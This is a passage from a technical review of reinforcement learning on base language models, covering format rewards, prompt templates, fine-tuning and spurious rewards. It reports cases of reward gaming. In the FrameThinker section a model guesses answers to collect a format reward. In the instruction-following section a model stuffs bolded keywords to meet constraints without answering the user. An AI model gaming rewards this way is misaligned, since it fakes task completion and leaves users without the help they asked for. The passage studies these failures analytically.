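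With much less exposure, the base model succeeded too rarely on the training problems for the reward to provide much training signal. More exposure improved the base model's performance on the long problems, leaving less room for reinforcement learning to improve it. The task slope in the toy model is likewise small when q is near 0 or 1. However, pass@128 has a ceiling, so some of the decline at high exposure would appear even if training continued to improve the model.

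### Skills in an unfamiliar setting

The setting of a problem's story also mattered. Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of every difficulty set in a zoo, plus a small share of problems set in a school that had only two operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on an equal mix of zoo and school problems with up to 20 operations.

If school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model didn't learn to solve the harder ones. At 1%, it learned to solve even those with 20 operations. The models could already do the necessary reasoning about zoos, so the ones that failed lacked enough experience of the same relations in a school. A model with a weak instruction-following prior may similarly be able to solve a problem but have little experience of applying that ability to text in this form.

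A share below 1% can be enough if the problems cover the full range of difficulty. In a separate experiment, school problems again made up 0.1% of the corpus, or about 10 million tokens, but covered 2 to 20 operations. After reinforcement learning on zoo problems alone, the model also did much better on school problems. The same number of tokens was not enough when they covered only the simplest problems.

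In some cases, the reinforcement learning mixture also needed enough school problems. When simple school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, a reinforcement learning mixture with up to 1% school problems produced little transfer. Raising their share of the mixture to 10% increased pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points.

The team also compared reinforcement learning with mid-training, which here meant more next-token prediction on solutions, mostly to problems with 11 to 14 operations. For the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on that range. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, using most of the computation for reinforcement learning worked better. With more total computation, reinforcement learning alone gave the highest pass@128 on those problems.

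### Reinforcement learning on unfinished base models

A corpus of generated word problems leaves out most of the text a normal base model is trained on. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) used a more ordinary mixture of 50 billion tokens. It contained web pages, Wikipedia, scientific papers and Stack Exchange threads, though its 20% share of mathematics was unusually high. They saved checkpoints of a 1B model throughout pretraining and applied GRPO to them to see how early GRPO would work.

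After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the checkpoint solved about 2% of GSM8K problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 18%. Four billion tokens is about a fifth of what a standard rule for compute-efficient training recommends for a model of this size.

The two scores come from different prompts. Bansal and colleagues gave the base checkpoints eight worked examples because these models couldn't reliably follow an instruction to answer a question. The trained models received no examples, since training had included a reward of 0.1 for correct formatting. The examples compensated for the base model's weak instruction following, so the 16-point gain is less likely to be mainly a format gain. But because the base score was measured with those examples, 2% isn't the success rate at which reinforcement learning began.

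Without examples, the initial rate was probably lower. If it was 0.2% on every problem, then with 32 responses per problem, about 6% of problems would get at least one correct response. That is about 32 of the 512 problems in each training step, so each update would have some correct responses to reinforce.

The result depends on the random seed, however. For some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, runs with certain seeds failed to improve. Bansal and colleagues show two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint whose rewards on the training problems look almost the same. On validation problems, the failed run reached a reward of only 10%, all of it from formatting, so it had learned to format answers but not to solve new problems. The main results use the successful seeds, so 18% shows what is possible at this stage rather than what a typical run achieves.

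The problem with seeds had disappeared by 10 billion tokens. Direct reinforcement learning then did about as well on GSM8K as SFT on one solution per problem followed by reinforcement learning. SFT alone on about 23 solutions per problem did better than direct reinforcement learning at pass@8 and pass@32.

Direct reinforcement learning was less successful on the harder MATH problems. The team tried two remedies:

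- They pretrained a 4B model on the same data. Its scores were higher before and after reinforcement learning, but the gain wasn't larger than for the 1B model.
- They pretrained a 1B model with another 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning. The gain from reinforcement learning became much larger.

The extra data included nearly 900 million tokens of conversational solutions to MATH-style problems. These could have improved the model's mathematics, its tendency to answer such questions, or both. The original mixture also contained text from FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions. So even the early checkpoints had probably been trained on some requests with answers, and the experiment doesn't show that a model could start learning from reward without such examples.

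### When training expands what a model can solve

Bansal and colleagues also dispute that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. In their experiments, direct reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When they applied SFT first, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They conclude that sharpening, where single-attempt accuracy rises but coverage doesn't, appears only when reinforcement learning follows SFT.

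Reinforcement learning can lower a model's success rate over many attempts even without a separate SFT stage before it. Yue and colleagues found that Qwen base models, given enough attempts, overtook the versions trained directly from them. The pass@64 of Zhao and colleagues' 150M model also fell after direct training. Bansal and colleagues tested only up to 32 attempts, and many of the Qwen crossovers came after that point, so they could have missed a similar one.

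Still, they may be partly right in suspecting that SFT leaves less to discover because the model has already seen solutions to the training questions. Pretraining can have the same effect. TinyGSM and the OpenMathInstruct datasets contain millions of solutions to problems generated from the GSM8K training set, so Zhao and colleagues' models went through something close to SFT before reinforcement learning began. Alibaba may have trained the Qwen models on similar data.

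Zhang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Pass@128 didn't improve on problem sizes that pretraining had covered well, but it did on somewhat larger ones. How much a model still has to learn about a task may therefore matter more than whether a developer calls the previous stage SFT or pretraining.

### A puzzle world with a known prior

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues went further and set the frequency of a single behaviour in advance. In their text puzzles, a key normally opens a chest four times out of five. Occasionally the rule has changed, and the key never works but another tool, such as a hammer, does. Every failed attempt produces the same message, so a single failure could be due to bad luck or a changed rule.

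If a fraction ν of chests have changed rules, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a change after k failures with the key:

ν / (ν + (1 − ν)·0.2ᵏ).

For ν = 0.05, the probability b that the rule has changed is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. On the last attempt, the hammer wins with probability b and the key wins with probability 0.8(1 − b), so switching is better when b is above 0.8/1.8, or about 44%. The player should try the key twice and then use the hammer.

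The team generated 9 million games by a player that switches with exactly the Bayesian probability, and trained small models on them from scratch. To measure a model's choice between the tools, they used the switch probability

s(k) = p(hammer) / (p(hammer) + p(key)),

where both probabilities come from the model after k failures. They calculated these directly instead of sampling. After one and two failures, the base models had switch probabilities of 22% and 56%, nearly the same as the Bayesian values.

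GRPO then made the choices more decisive. After one failure, when the key is still the better choice, the probability of switching fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, it rose from 56% to 77%. The key earns most of the rewards overall, but GRPO compares attempts at the same puzzle, so training didn't simply make the models use the key more.

### All nine rules or none

To make switching rare, the team replaced most of the games with ones by a player that keeps using the key until it has failed four times, which is too late for switching to help. They used seven levels of rarity. After two failures, the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions at the most common level and 1 of 23,000 at the rarest.

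They ran GRPO 210 times and tested nine rules, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. The model learned to switch tools on none of the rules in 138 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some in the other 19. In the successful runs, the model seems to have learned a general habit of trying the other tool after repeated failure, which would also explain how a model can improve on a rule where it never sampled the switch.

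When the switch was most common, 21 of 30 runs took off, which the team defined as learning more than half the rules. None of the 90 runs took off when the switch appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer. Those runs reduced the small probability that the base model gave the switch by between a quarter and a half. Training continued to reward the key while the alternative almost never appeared.

### The expected number of successful groups

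Which runs would take off looked random until the team counted successful groups, those in which at least one attempt switches at the right time and wins. Let qᵢ be the base model's probability of doing this in one attempt at problem i. If each problem appears r times and each group has N attempts, the expected number of successful groups over a run is

D = Σᵢ r(1 − (1 − qᵢ)ᴺ).

The team fitted a curve to the outcomes of 400 runs and estimated the chance of take-off at about 10% when D = 10, 50% when D = 35 and 90% when D = 80. They could calculate D before training, so it can help in judging whether a run has enough data and computation to find a rare behaviour.

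This helps explain why larger groups did worse with the same total number of attempts. Each standard run had 102,400 attempts, and a switch could win only on problems with a changed rule, which were about one in twenty. The table assumes a 2% chance of a winning switch in each attempt at such a problem. The last column gives the actual results at the most common level of switching.

| Group size | Groups | Groups where a switch can win | Expected successful groups | Runs that took off |
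|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 99 | 9 of 10 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 320 | 88 | 9 of 10 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 80 | 58 | 3 of 10 |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | 20 | 1 of 10 |

Every row has about 102 expected winning attempts, but with groups of 256, there can't be many more than 20 successful groups, however often the model tries the hammer. In the real models, the success rate also varied between problems, which lowers the number of successful groups further when groups are large.

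Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues say that a second successful attempt adds little because the group already favours the hammer. This can't be the whole explanation. If m of N attempts succeed, each successful attempt has an advantage of 1 − m/N, so their total positive advantage is m(1 − m/N). In a group of 256, this total is almost twice as large for two successful attempts as for one. The number of successful groups predicts the outcome well, but it isn't clear why it predicts the outcome better than the number of successful attempts.

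Practice on a problem made later success on it more likely, so the count from the base model became an underestimate. In the other experiments, with groups of four and the same number of groups, all 10 runs took off when each problem appeared 32 times, but only 6 of 10 did when every problem was new. A lack of different problems therefore didn't explain the failures. More training steps weren't enough by themselves, since spreading the same 1,600 problems over four times as many steps left the result at 6 of 10 runs.

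Small groups also saved computation when Bansal and colleagues trained an OLMo 2 1B model. Groups of 5 and 64 responses per problem led to similar final accuracy on GSM8K, but groups of 5 usually reached it with less computation, especially on problems that the base model had solved in at most 8 of 64 attempts. These runs continued until accuracy stopped improving, whereas the puzzle runs had a fixed length, so a shortage of successful groups was less likely to determine the outcome.

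### What a larger budget can reach

With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions. The fitted curve predicted 15.1. For a switch ten times rarer, the curve implies that about half the runs would succeed with 40 times the original number of attempts.

Restarting from the base model wasted part of that budget. When the team gave each seed one long run, 9 of 10 took off, but when they split the same budget into eight runs per seed, only 3 of 10 seeds had any run that took off. A model can make useful progress before the change becomes visible, and restarting discards that progress.

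The team also varied the learning rate, optimizer, model size and form of GRPO across 910 runs. In every setting, the number of successful groups was a better predictor than the number of attempts or different problems, but the threshold varied. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimizer required two to three times as many successful groups, and either a strong penalty for drift or dividing the advantages by their standard deviation required about one and a half times as many. The curve didn't predict the results for lower learning rates or new model sizes when it was fitted without them.

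### From small models to large ones

These experiments can show that changing the pretraining data changes what reinforcement learning achieves, but their numerical thresholds probably won't apply to other models. If the early checkpoint in the GSM8K experiment did start at a success rate of 0.2%, it would have had nearly 35 successful groups in its first training step, yet some of its runs still failed.

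The sudden take-off may also depend on the simplicity of the puzzles. All the rules have the same structure, so a model can solve every puzzle with one habit. A large model might learn to box its answers just as suddenly, but it probably wouldn't learn to solve competition problems that suddenly, because they have less in common with each other.

Model size can reverse a result. Zhao and colleagues' 150M-parameter models usually converged on code, but their 1B-parameter models converged on prose when the corpus contained it. A team that tested only the smaller size could have concluded that reinforcement learning favours code.

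None of the four pretraining experiments removed answered requests from the corpus. Zhao and colleagues changed the type of solution, and Zhang and colleagues changed the difficulty and the story. The puzzle models learned from complete games in a language of 108 tokens, and they nearly always gave valid commands in ordinary games. The control that the response-tuning studies lacked, a model pretrained without answered requests, is therefore still missing, though pretraining on known data could provide it.

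Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues translated their puzzles into ordinary English and tried them on Olmo 3 7B. When they scored individual decisions, the fully post-trained model switched more readily on rules where its preference for the usual tool was weaker, as they had expected. But it won only 60% of complete games in the normal world, and almost every loss came from a reply that wasn't a valid action. They couldn't run the reinforcement learning experiment because even the post-trained model didn't follow the game's format reliably enough.

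## Training runs that vary the prompt, the format reward or the starting model

A developer whose model seldom gives usable answers can rarely afford to pretrain another, but changing the prompt, rewarding correct formatting, or briefly training the model on examples before reinforcement learning is much cheaper. Several teams have tested one of these changes by repeating the reinforcement learning with it. Most tried only a few models, and what worked for one model often failed for another.

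### The same weights under different templates

Liu and colleagues measured how often base models answer a question under three prompts: DeepSeek's R1 template, the question with no template, and the Qwen-Math template, which marks the speakers with special tokens and asks for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer. The R1 template worked best for the Llama and DeepSeek models. The Qwen2.5 models did best with no template, answering every question.

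Liu and colleagues also measured how often two Qwen2.5-Math models answered correctly on five standard benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 0.0 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Question alone | 33.1 | 38.2 |

Each column describes a single set of weights, so changing the prompt alone moves the 7B model between 38% and almost zero. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, in which case solutions would have followed bare questions in the training text. Alibaba did use question-answer pairs from its chat models' data, but how it formatted them is a guess.

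A score of zero could mean that the model stopped answering, put its answers where the extractor couldn't find them, or reasoned worse. The scores also come from greedy decoding, so some sampled responses could still have been right.

### Losing an ability and rebuilding it

Liu and colleagues then trained the 1.5B model with each of the three templates and each of four question sets, which ranged from 57,000 varied competition problems to 2,000 basic arithmetic exercises. Given a suitable question set, the model reached about 40% with any of the templates.

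The run with the R1 template therefore gained about 32 points, and the run with the bare question gained about 7. Both ended with roughly the same accuracy, so about 25 points of the larger gain only restored what the model could already do with a better prompt. The template doesn't change the weights, and the ability comes back as soon as the template is removed, so training has to restore the model's use of that ability when the template is present. Liu and colleagues instead describe the template as destroying the ability and reinforcement learning as reconstructing it. As with the format gains in released models, the size of the improvement depends heavily on how the base model was prompted.

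The choice of questions mattered much more with the R1 template, where narrow question sets led to lower final accuracy. With the Qwen-Math template, training on GSM8K alone gave the best result, and these school problems nearly doubled the model's accuracy on much harder tests. Liu and colleagues conclude that when a model has a suitable template, training only needs to reinforce its existing reasoning, and easy questions are enough for that.

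This also suggests that the R1 template disrupted more than where the model put its answer. If placement had been the only problem, the model should have been able to learn it from easy questions too.

### A prompt in place of a format reward

R1-Zero's training included a separate reward for correct formatting, which Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) left out in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B with PPO and gave a reward of 1 if the answer inside the answer tags matched the key, and 0 otherwise. Their prompt added to the R1 paragraph an explicit instruction to put the answer inside the tags and a warning that a program would look for the final answer in a box.

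Hu and colleagues were surprised that the base models often produced the right format from the start. Training soon made it more common, as the toy model would predict. They also sampled 64 responses per question. If only 2% of responses are both correct and readable, a group of 64 still has about a 73% chance of containing at least one.

The 32B model scored 48.1% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek reported 47.0% for its own R1-Zero-style run from the same base model, which took about ten times as many steps. The two runs differed in many other ways, but leaving out the format reward evidently did no great harm.

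It is less clear that the wording of the prompt caused this result. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had scored zero with nearly the same prompt. The difference could come from the extra sentences, the general-purpose base model, or the use of sampling instead of greedy decoding. Hu and colleagues didn't train with a second prompt, so their runs can't separate these explanations.

### Ten base models

All the runs described earlier in this section started from Qwen2.5 models, which answer unusually readily. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied GRPO to six Qwen2.5 base models and four others: Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Mistral-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each model trained on about 8,000 problems from GSM8K and MATH, with easier problems for the weaker models.

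In preliminary runs, the team gave weak instruction followers a prompt with speaker markers and a request for a boxed answer. Early in training, these models produced a lot of irrelevant or nonsensical text, and training became unstable. The team therefore gave Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and the two smallest Qwen models a simpler prompt, which contained the word "Question", the problem, the word "Answer" and an invitation to think step by step. This prompt left out the unfamiliar markers and the box, and it resembled ordinary web text.

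Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks then rose for every model. Llama-3.1-8B went from 10.6% to 22.0%, Mistral-7B from 5.3% to 18.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B from 40.3% to 55.2%. For the weakest models, much of the increase came from easy problems. Mistral-7B rose from 21.2% to 75.0% on GSM8K, but only from 4.2% to 15.8% on MATH-500. It also began to produce incoherent text in a mixture of languages. Some of these gains probably came from the models learning to stop and give a readable answer, and the scores don't separate this from better mathematics.

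The ten runs don't isolate the effect of the base model because the prompts and problems also differed. The team made one cleaner comparison by training Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same three levels of difficulty. On the hardest level, Mistral-7B earned too little reward and its training collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B did worst on the easiest level and best on the hardest. The same questions can therefore be too hard for one base model and too easy for another of similar size.

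Mistral-Small-24B also behaved differently from the Qwen models that Yue and colleagues had tested. After training, its pass@k stayed 13 to 30 points above its base model's for every k up to 128, averaged over AIME 2024 and another competition set. Zeng and colleagues take this as evidence that training improved the model's reasoning and did not just reorder existing answers. But the base model was given the prompt with markers and a box, so unreadable answers may have lowered its pass@k. In some Qwen tests, too, the base model overtook the trained one only after 128 attempts.

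### A penalty for missing the box

The SimpleRL-Zoo team normally rewarded any correct answer, whatever its format. To test a stricter rule, they gave a reward of −1 to every response that lacked the required format, such as a box around the final answer. Under this rule, Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer, but its accuracy didn't improve, and training eventually collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but later in training its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter.

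The table shows the penalty's effect by giving the advantages of the four responses to "What is 17 × 6?" under each rule, assuming that a wrong answer in a box earns 0.

| Response | Any correct answer earns 1 | Penalty of −1 for no box |
|---|---|---|
| A: right, in a box | +0.5 | +1.25 |
| B: right, no box | +0.5 | −0.75 |
| C: wrong, in a box | −0.5 | +0.25 |
| D: no answer | −0.5 | −0.75 |

The strict rule discourages B and encourages C. If most of a model's correct responses look like B, training makes most of its correct reasoning less likely.

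The right-hand column matches the earlier example with an R1-Zero-style format reward, because the penalty subtracts 1 from every total and GRPO removes any constant the whole group shares. Punishing bad format is therefore no harsher than rewarding good format by the same amount. R1-Zero trained successfully with a similar reward, perhaps because it started from a much larger base model and used a template in plain English.

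These results may differ from the toy model, in which a format reward helps a model that rarely uses the box, because the two make different comparisons. The toy model assumes that an answer outside the box earns nothing, with or without the format reward. SimpleRL-Zoo compares the penalty with a checker that reads answers anywhere, which makes format competence nearly 1 without any training. A third run, with a strict checker and no penalty, would show whether the penalty caused the damage.

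None of this explains the late decline of Qwen2.5-7B. When every response in a group has the right format, the penalty doesn't change the advantages. Zeng and colleagues think strict formatting restricts exploration, but they don't show how it would do so in a model that already complies.

### A safe guess and a risky tool call

A format reward can also fail when the model knows the format well, if some well-formed responses are much easier to produce than others. He, Qu and colleagues (2025) found this in *FrameThinker*, with a model that answers questions about long videos. The model first sees a few frames spread across the video. On each turn it can request more frames from one part of the video, look up the frame number for a given time, or give its final answer.

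They started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained as an assistant, and fine-tuned it on 2,392 examples of these actions. With a format reward about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly learned to stop requesting frames and answer immediately. A badly written request ended the attempt with no reward, while a random guess in the right form still earned the format reward.

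Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an immediate guess is always well formed and is right 30% of the time. Requesting frames leads to a format error 30% of the time, but when it doesn't, the final answer is right 60% of the time. With an accuracy reward of 1 and a format reward of w, the expected totals are:

- immediate guess: w + 0.3
- requesting frames: 0.7(w + 0.6) = 0.7w + 0.42

Without a format reward, requesting frames earns more reward than guessing (0.42 against 0.30). With w = 1, guessing earns more (1.30 against 1.12). Guessing becomes the better choice once w exceeds 0.4, so a small format reward may be harmless, while a large one teaches the model to guess without requesting frames.

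He and colleagues removed the format reward because a faulty request already ruled out an accuracy reward. When they tried adding a bonus for every action, the model repeated the same simple request or tried to perform several actions in one turn, and its reasoning became meaningless repetition. Giving the bonus only when the final answer was correct prevented this collapse. Some requests still had little to do with the reasoning before them, for example when the model reasoned about one part of the video and asked for frames from another. The team then added a program that gave such attempts a reward of zero.

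### Reasoning habits in the starting model

Two base models that can both answer in the right form can still learn at very different rates. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 3, 5 and 4 with (3 + 5) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but after the same training Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

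Before reinforcement learning, Qwen's responses included checking a result, abandoning a failed approach, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target more often than Llama's did. Gandhi and colleagues briefly fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions with these habits and then repeated the reinforcement learning. This time Llama did as well as Qwen or better. The fine-tuning worked about as well when the example solutions ended in wrong answers, but fine-tuning on filler text of the same length didn't help. So the improvement came from the reasoning habits rather than from correct examples or practice at writing long responses.

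Wrong examples may work in Countdown because a player who keeps trying combinations and checking each one has a good chance of finding the solution, and checking takes only simple arithmetic. They could do more harm in a subject where mistakes are hard to notice.

Reinforcement learning can also make these habits common without that preparation. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o to look for a similar list of habits in their models' responses. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% during training, and in Llama-3.1-8B, checking and going through cases became three to four times as common. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B already had the habits and changed little. A habit that is rare in the base model can therefore spread if it sometimes leads to a reward. It isn't clear how rare the habit can be, because the Llama model that stalled on Countdown was smaller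 than the Mistral and Llama models here and trained on a different task.

### Training on instructions themselves

The experiments above use the format only to check an answer. Some developers instead train a model to obey exact instructions, such as a limit on the number of sentences. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) did this with GRPO in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They added one or more constraints to each request, wrote a program to check each kind of constraint, and rewarded each response for every constraint it met.

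They measured the results on IFEval, whose 25 kinds of constraint also appeared in training, and on IFBench, a new test with 58 kinds that didn't. The table compares base models with models that had already been post-trained. Tülu 3 DPO is a post-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B base | – | 88.2 | – | 54.1 |
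| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 81.1 | 92.2 | 25.2 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | – | 87.8 | – | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 74.7 | 89.1 | 31.3 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 base | – | 70.4 | – | 46.6 |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7 | 74.5 | 16.7 | 44.6 |

The base models finished 1 to 4 points lower on IFEval than their post-trained counterparts, and 2 to 10 points higher on the unfamiliar constraints of IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues credit the higher IFBench scores to a template that told the base models to reason before answering, so starting from a base model may not be better in itself.

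Pyatkin and colleagues couldn't score the base models before training because those models have no chat template, so the table leaves their starting scores blank and we can't tell how much they improved. The SimpleRL-Zoo team tested two of the same base models on IFEval with their own setup and got 16.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 21.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. They used a different prompt and may have scored more strictly, so subtracting their scores from the final ones would give only a rough estimate of the gain.

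Even a model that just continues the text can earn some reward here. For example, a rambling forum thread may stay under a 40-sentence limit by accident. This makes it easier for a base model to start learning, but the reward doesn't measure whether the response does what the user asked.

In one example, the user asks how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and wants a response with several keywords, highlighted sections and at least 972 words. The trained model repeats the keywords in bold over and over to satisfy the constraints, and never works out the price. GPT-4.1 judged how well responses answered the requests with the constraints removed, and preferred the ones from before this training.

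Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward from a model trained on human preferences. Before reinforcement learning, the same Tülu model scored 33.5 on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. After training, it scored 21.3 without the second reward and 31.6 with it. But the second reward also lowered the IFBench score from 44.6 to 30.

The Qwen2.5-7B base model scored only 15.3% on GSM8K after its constraint training. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this to its lack of post-training, but the SimpleRL-Zoo team measured 88.2% for the same base model with no post-training. A poorly matched prompt could explain much of the difference, or the constraint training could have made the model worse at answering ordinary questions. Testing the original base model with the prompt used after constraint training would help to decide between these explanations.

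### Fine-tuning first, and how much

The traditional way to teach a format is supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The SimpleRL-Zoo team tested how the amount matters by fine-tuning Mistral-Small-24B on OpenHermes-2.5, a general collection of requests and answers, in batches of 512. They then trained each version with the same GRPO settings and recorded its best result in 100 iterations:

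| Fine-tuning steps | Six-benchmark average | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6 | 92.0 | 70.6 | 45.0 |
| 10 | 48.2 | 93.0 | 69.4 | 44.1 |
| 20 | 44.6 | 92.6 | 65.2 | 38.4 |
| 200 | 38.9 | 90.3 | 59.0 | 26.9 |
| 1,000 | 34.4 | 88.9 | 48.8 | 18.1 |
| 4,000 | 34.0 | 87.7 | 52.0 | 21.6 |

Ten steps, or about 5,000 examples, lowered scores only slightly. A thousand steps lowered them by 15 points on average, and nearly all of the loss was on the harder tests. Fine-tuning on short mathematics solutions had a similar effect. It improved the model at first, but the model then reached lower scores after reinforcement learning and developed less checking and backtracking. The team suggests that imitating short solutions limits how much a model can explore.

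However, this model could already answer with the team's prompt, so the experiment shows the drawback of fine-tuning but not the benefit it might bring to a weaker model. The content of the examples also matters. Gandhi and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to prepare Llama, and it made the later training much more effective.

The 2026 experiments with OLMo-2-1B and with Bansal and colleagues' early checkpoints are broadly consistent with using little fine-tuning. A small amount taught the form of an answer, and reinforcement learning raised pass@32 only when no separate fine-tuning stage came before it. Hewitt and colleagues also showed, using models fine-tuned on chess, that habits learned in fine-tuning can override the current request.

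### What each remedy costs

A developer can combine several remedies for low format competence, and each has its own drawback.

| Remedy | How it helps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simpler prompt, with a checker that reads answers anywhere | More of the existing answers count | The checker has more ways to misread an answer, and the model may never learn the stricter format |
| Worked examples in the prompt | They show the format without changing the weights | Every sample needs a longer prompt, and the model may come to depend on it |
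| Partial reward for format | Groups with no correct answer still carry a signal | Wrong answers and safe guesses can earn reward |
| Supervised fine-tuning | It makes the format common before training starts | Someone has to supply responses, and too many can limit later gains |
| Mid-training | It can teach the format and the subject together | It needs much more text and computation |
| Replay of failed attempts | Responses that would earn nothing become successes | The request must have parts that a program can remove |

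Worked examples don't always help. The two Qwen2.5-Math models scored much higher with them than with the R1 template, but higher still with the question alone. A partial reward is safer when it is small, but Bansal and colleagues gave only 0.1 for formatting, and one of their failed runs still received nothing beyond that on new problems.

Liu and colleagues found that mid-training had a large effect on a weak model. Llama-3.2-3B barely improved when they trained it with the R1 template. The same training produced much larger gains in a version that had continued pretraining on mathematical web text, and in another that had then been trained for two passes over questions joined to their answers. The added text taught both mathematics and the habit of answering, so the experiment doesn't show which one the original model lacked.

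*Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) applies replay, the most unusual remedy in the table, to requests with several requirements. If a model has an independent 60% chance of meeting each of five requirements, only about 8% of its responses meet all five, and a group of six responses has a 38% chance of including at least one that meets them all. Most of the failures still meet some of the requirements.

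The method samples six responses and selects two that failed. Early in training it favours responses in which the model was uncertain about its next tokens, and later it gives more weight to those that met more requirements. For each selected response, it deletes the unmet requirements from the request and trains on the same response with a reward of 1, while keeping the original request and response in the training data with a reward of 0. The two requests differ only in the deleted requirements, so the model can learn from the contrast which ones it missed. An average score over all the requirements doesn't provide this information, because two responses with the same score may have failed in different ways.

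Zhang and colleagues report better results than other methods with less computation, although they need a second language model to judge requirements, such as style, that a program can't check. They also started only from models already trained to follow instructions. For a base model that never uses the box, replay would solve only part of the problem. Response B, which has the right answer but no box, would count as a success for a request that doesn't mention a box. Its arithmetic would then earn a reward, but the model would still not have seen a boxed answer.

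## Training with rewards that say nothing about correctness

A format reward can raise accuracy even though it doesn't depend on whether answers are right. Some researchers have instead rewarded wrong answers or given rewards at random, and accuracy still sometimes rose. Such rewards can't teach a model which answers are right, so any real improvement must come from something the starting model could already do or nearly do.

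### Five rewards for one model

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps under each of five rewards. They call a reward spurious if it has little, no or negative relation to whether the answer is correct. The last two columns show the gains in percentage points.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A match with the answer key | 29.1 | 15.3 |
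| Majority vote | A match with the starting model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | – |
| Incorrect answer | A match with that most common answer, on questions where it is wrong | 24.1 | 10.2 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 | 10.2 |
| Format | Any box with something in it | 13.8 | 10.3 |

Giving rewards at random with a probability of 0.1%, 30% or 70%, instead of 50%, led to similar gains at different speeds. With a probability of zero, nothing changed.

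Most of these rewards still encourage a usable format, because the checker must be able to read an answer to match it to a label, even a wrong one. Only the coin-flip rewards depend on neither the form nor the content of a response.

The gains were much smaller on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the model's training data cutoff. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

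Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on other models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved clearly with all the non-random rewards. OLMo 2 stayed about the same unless the rewards were correct, and spurious rewards mostly did little for the Llama 3 models or made them worse.

They also tried a method from Wang and colleagues that trains on a single problem with its correct answer. This raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 26.0 points but often had no effect on other model families. One answer can't teach a model much mathematics. The format reward is a rough control. If both runs taught the model to box its answers equally well, learning the format could account for about half of the 26 points.

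### Reasoning in code

Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python in its reasoning, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. After training with spurious rewards, the model wrote code in about 90% or more of its answers. Shao and colleagues also increased the use of code directly, by prompting for it or rewarding it, and accuracy rose each time.

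Using code more often can't explain the whole gain. The figures imply a starting accuracy of 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, using code 90% of the time would have given 57.6%, and using it every time would have given 60.9%. Random rewards brought the model to about 71%. So at least 10 of the 21 points must come from something else, such as finishing more answers or making fewer mistakes in the code. The share due to using code more often could be even smaller if the model had mainly been using code on easier problems.

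The prompt may account for some of the remaining gain. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in *Reasoning or Memorization?* and found that the starting model did much better without the chat template, as in Liu and colleagues' tests. They concluded that training mostly brought the model back to its score without the template. Chandak and colleagues also put *Spurious Rewards* first in their list of papers with questionable baselines.

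A poorly matched template explains why there was so much accuracy to recover, but not how random rewards recovered it. Unboxed answers can't have been the only problem, because then the format reward should have helped at least as much as the random reward.

### Rewarding format and length

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested how far form alone can go. Their format reward was 1 if a response followed the usual layout of a solution and a mathematics library could read its notation. They then added a length reward. For a response that uses a fraction x of the maximum length, it is

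- 1 − (1 − 2x)² for x up to 0.5
- 1 − 2(2x − 1)² for x above 0.5.

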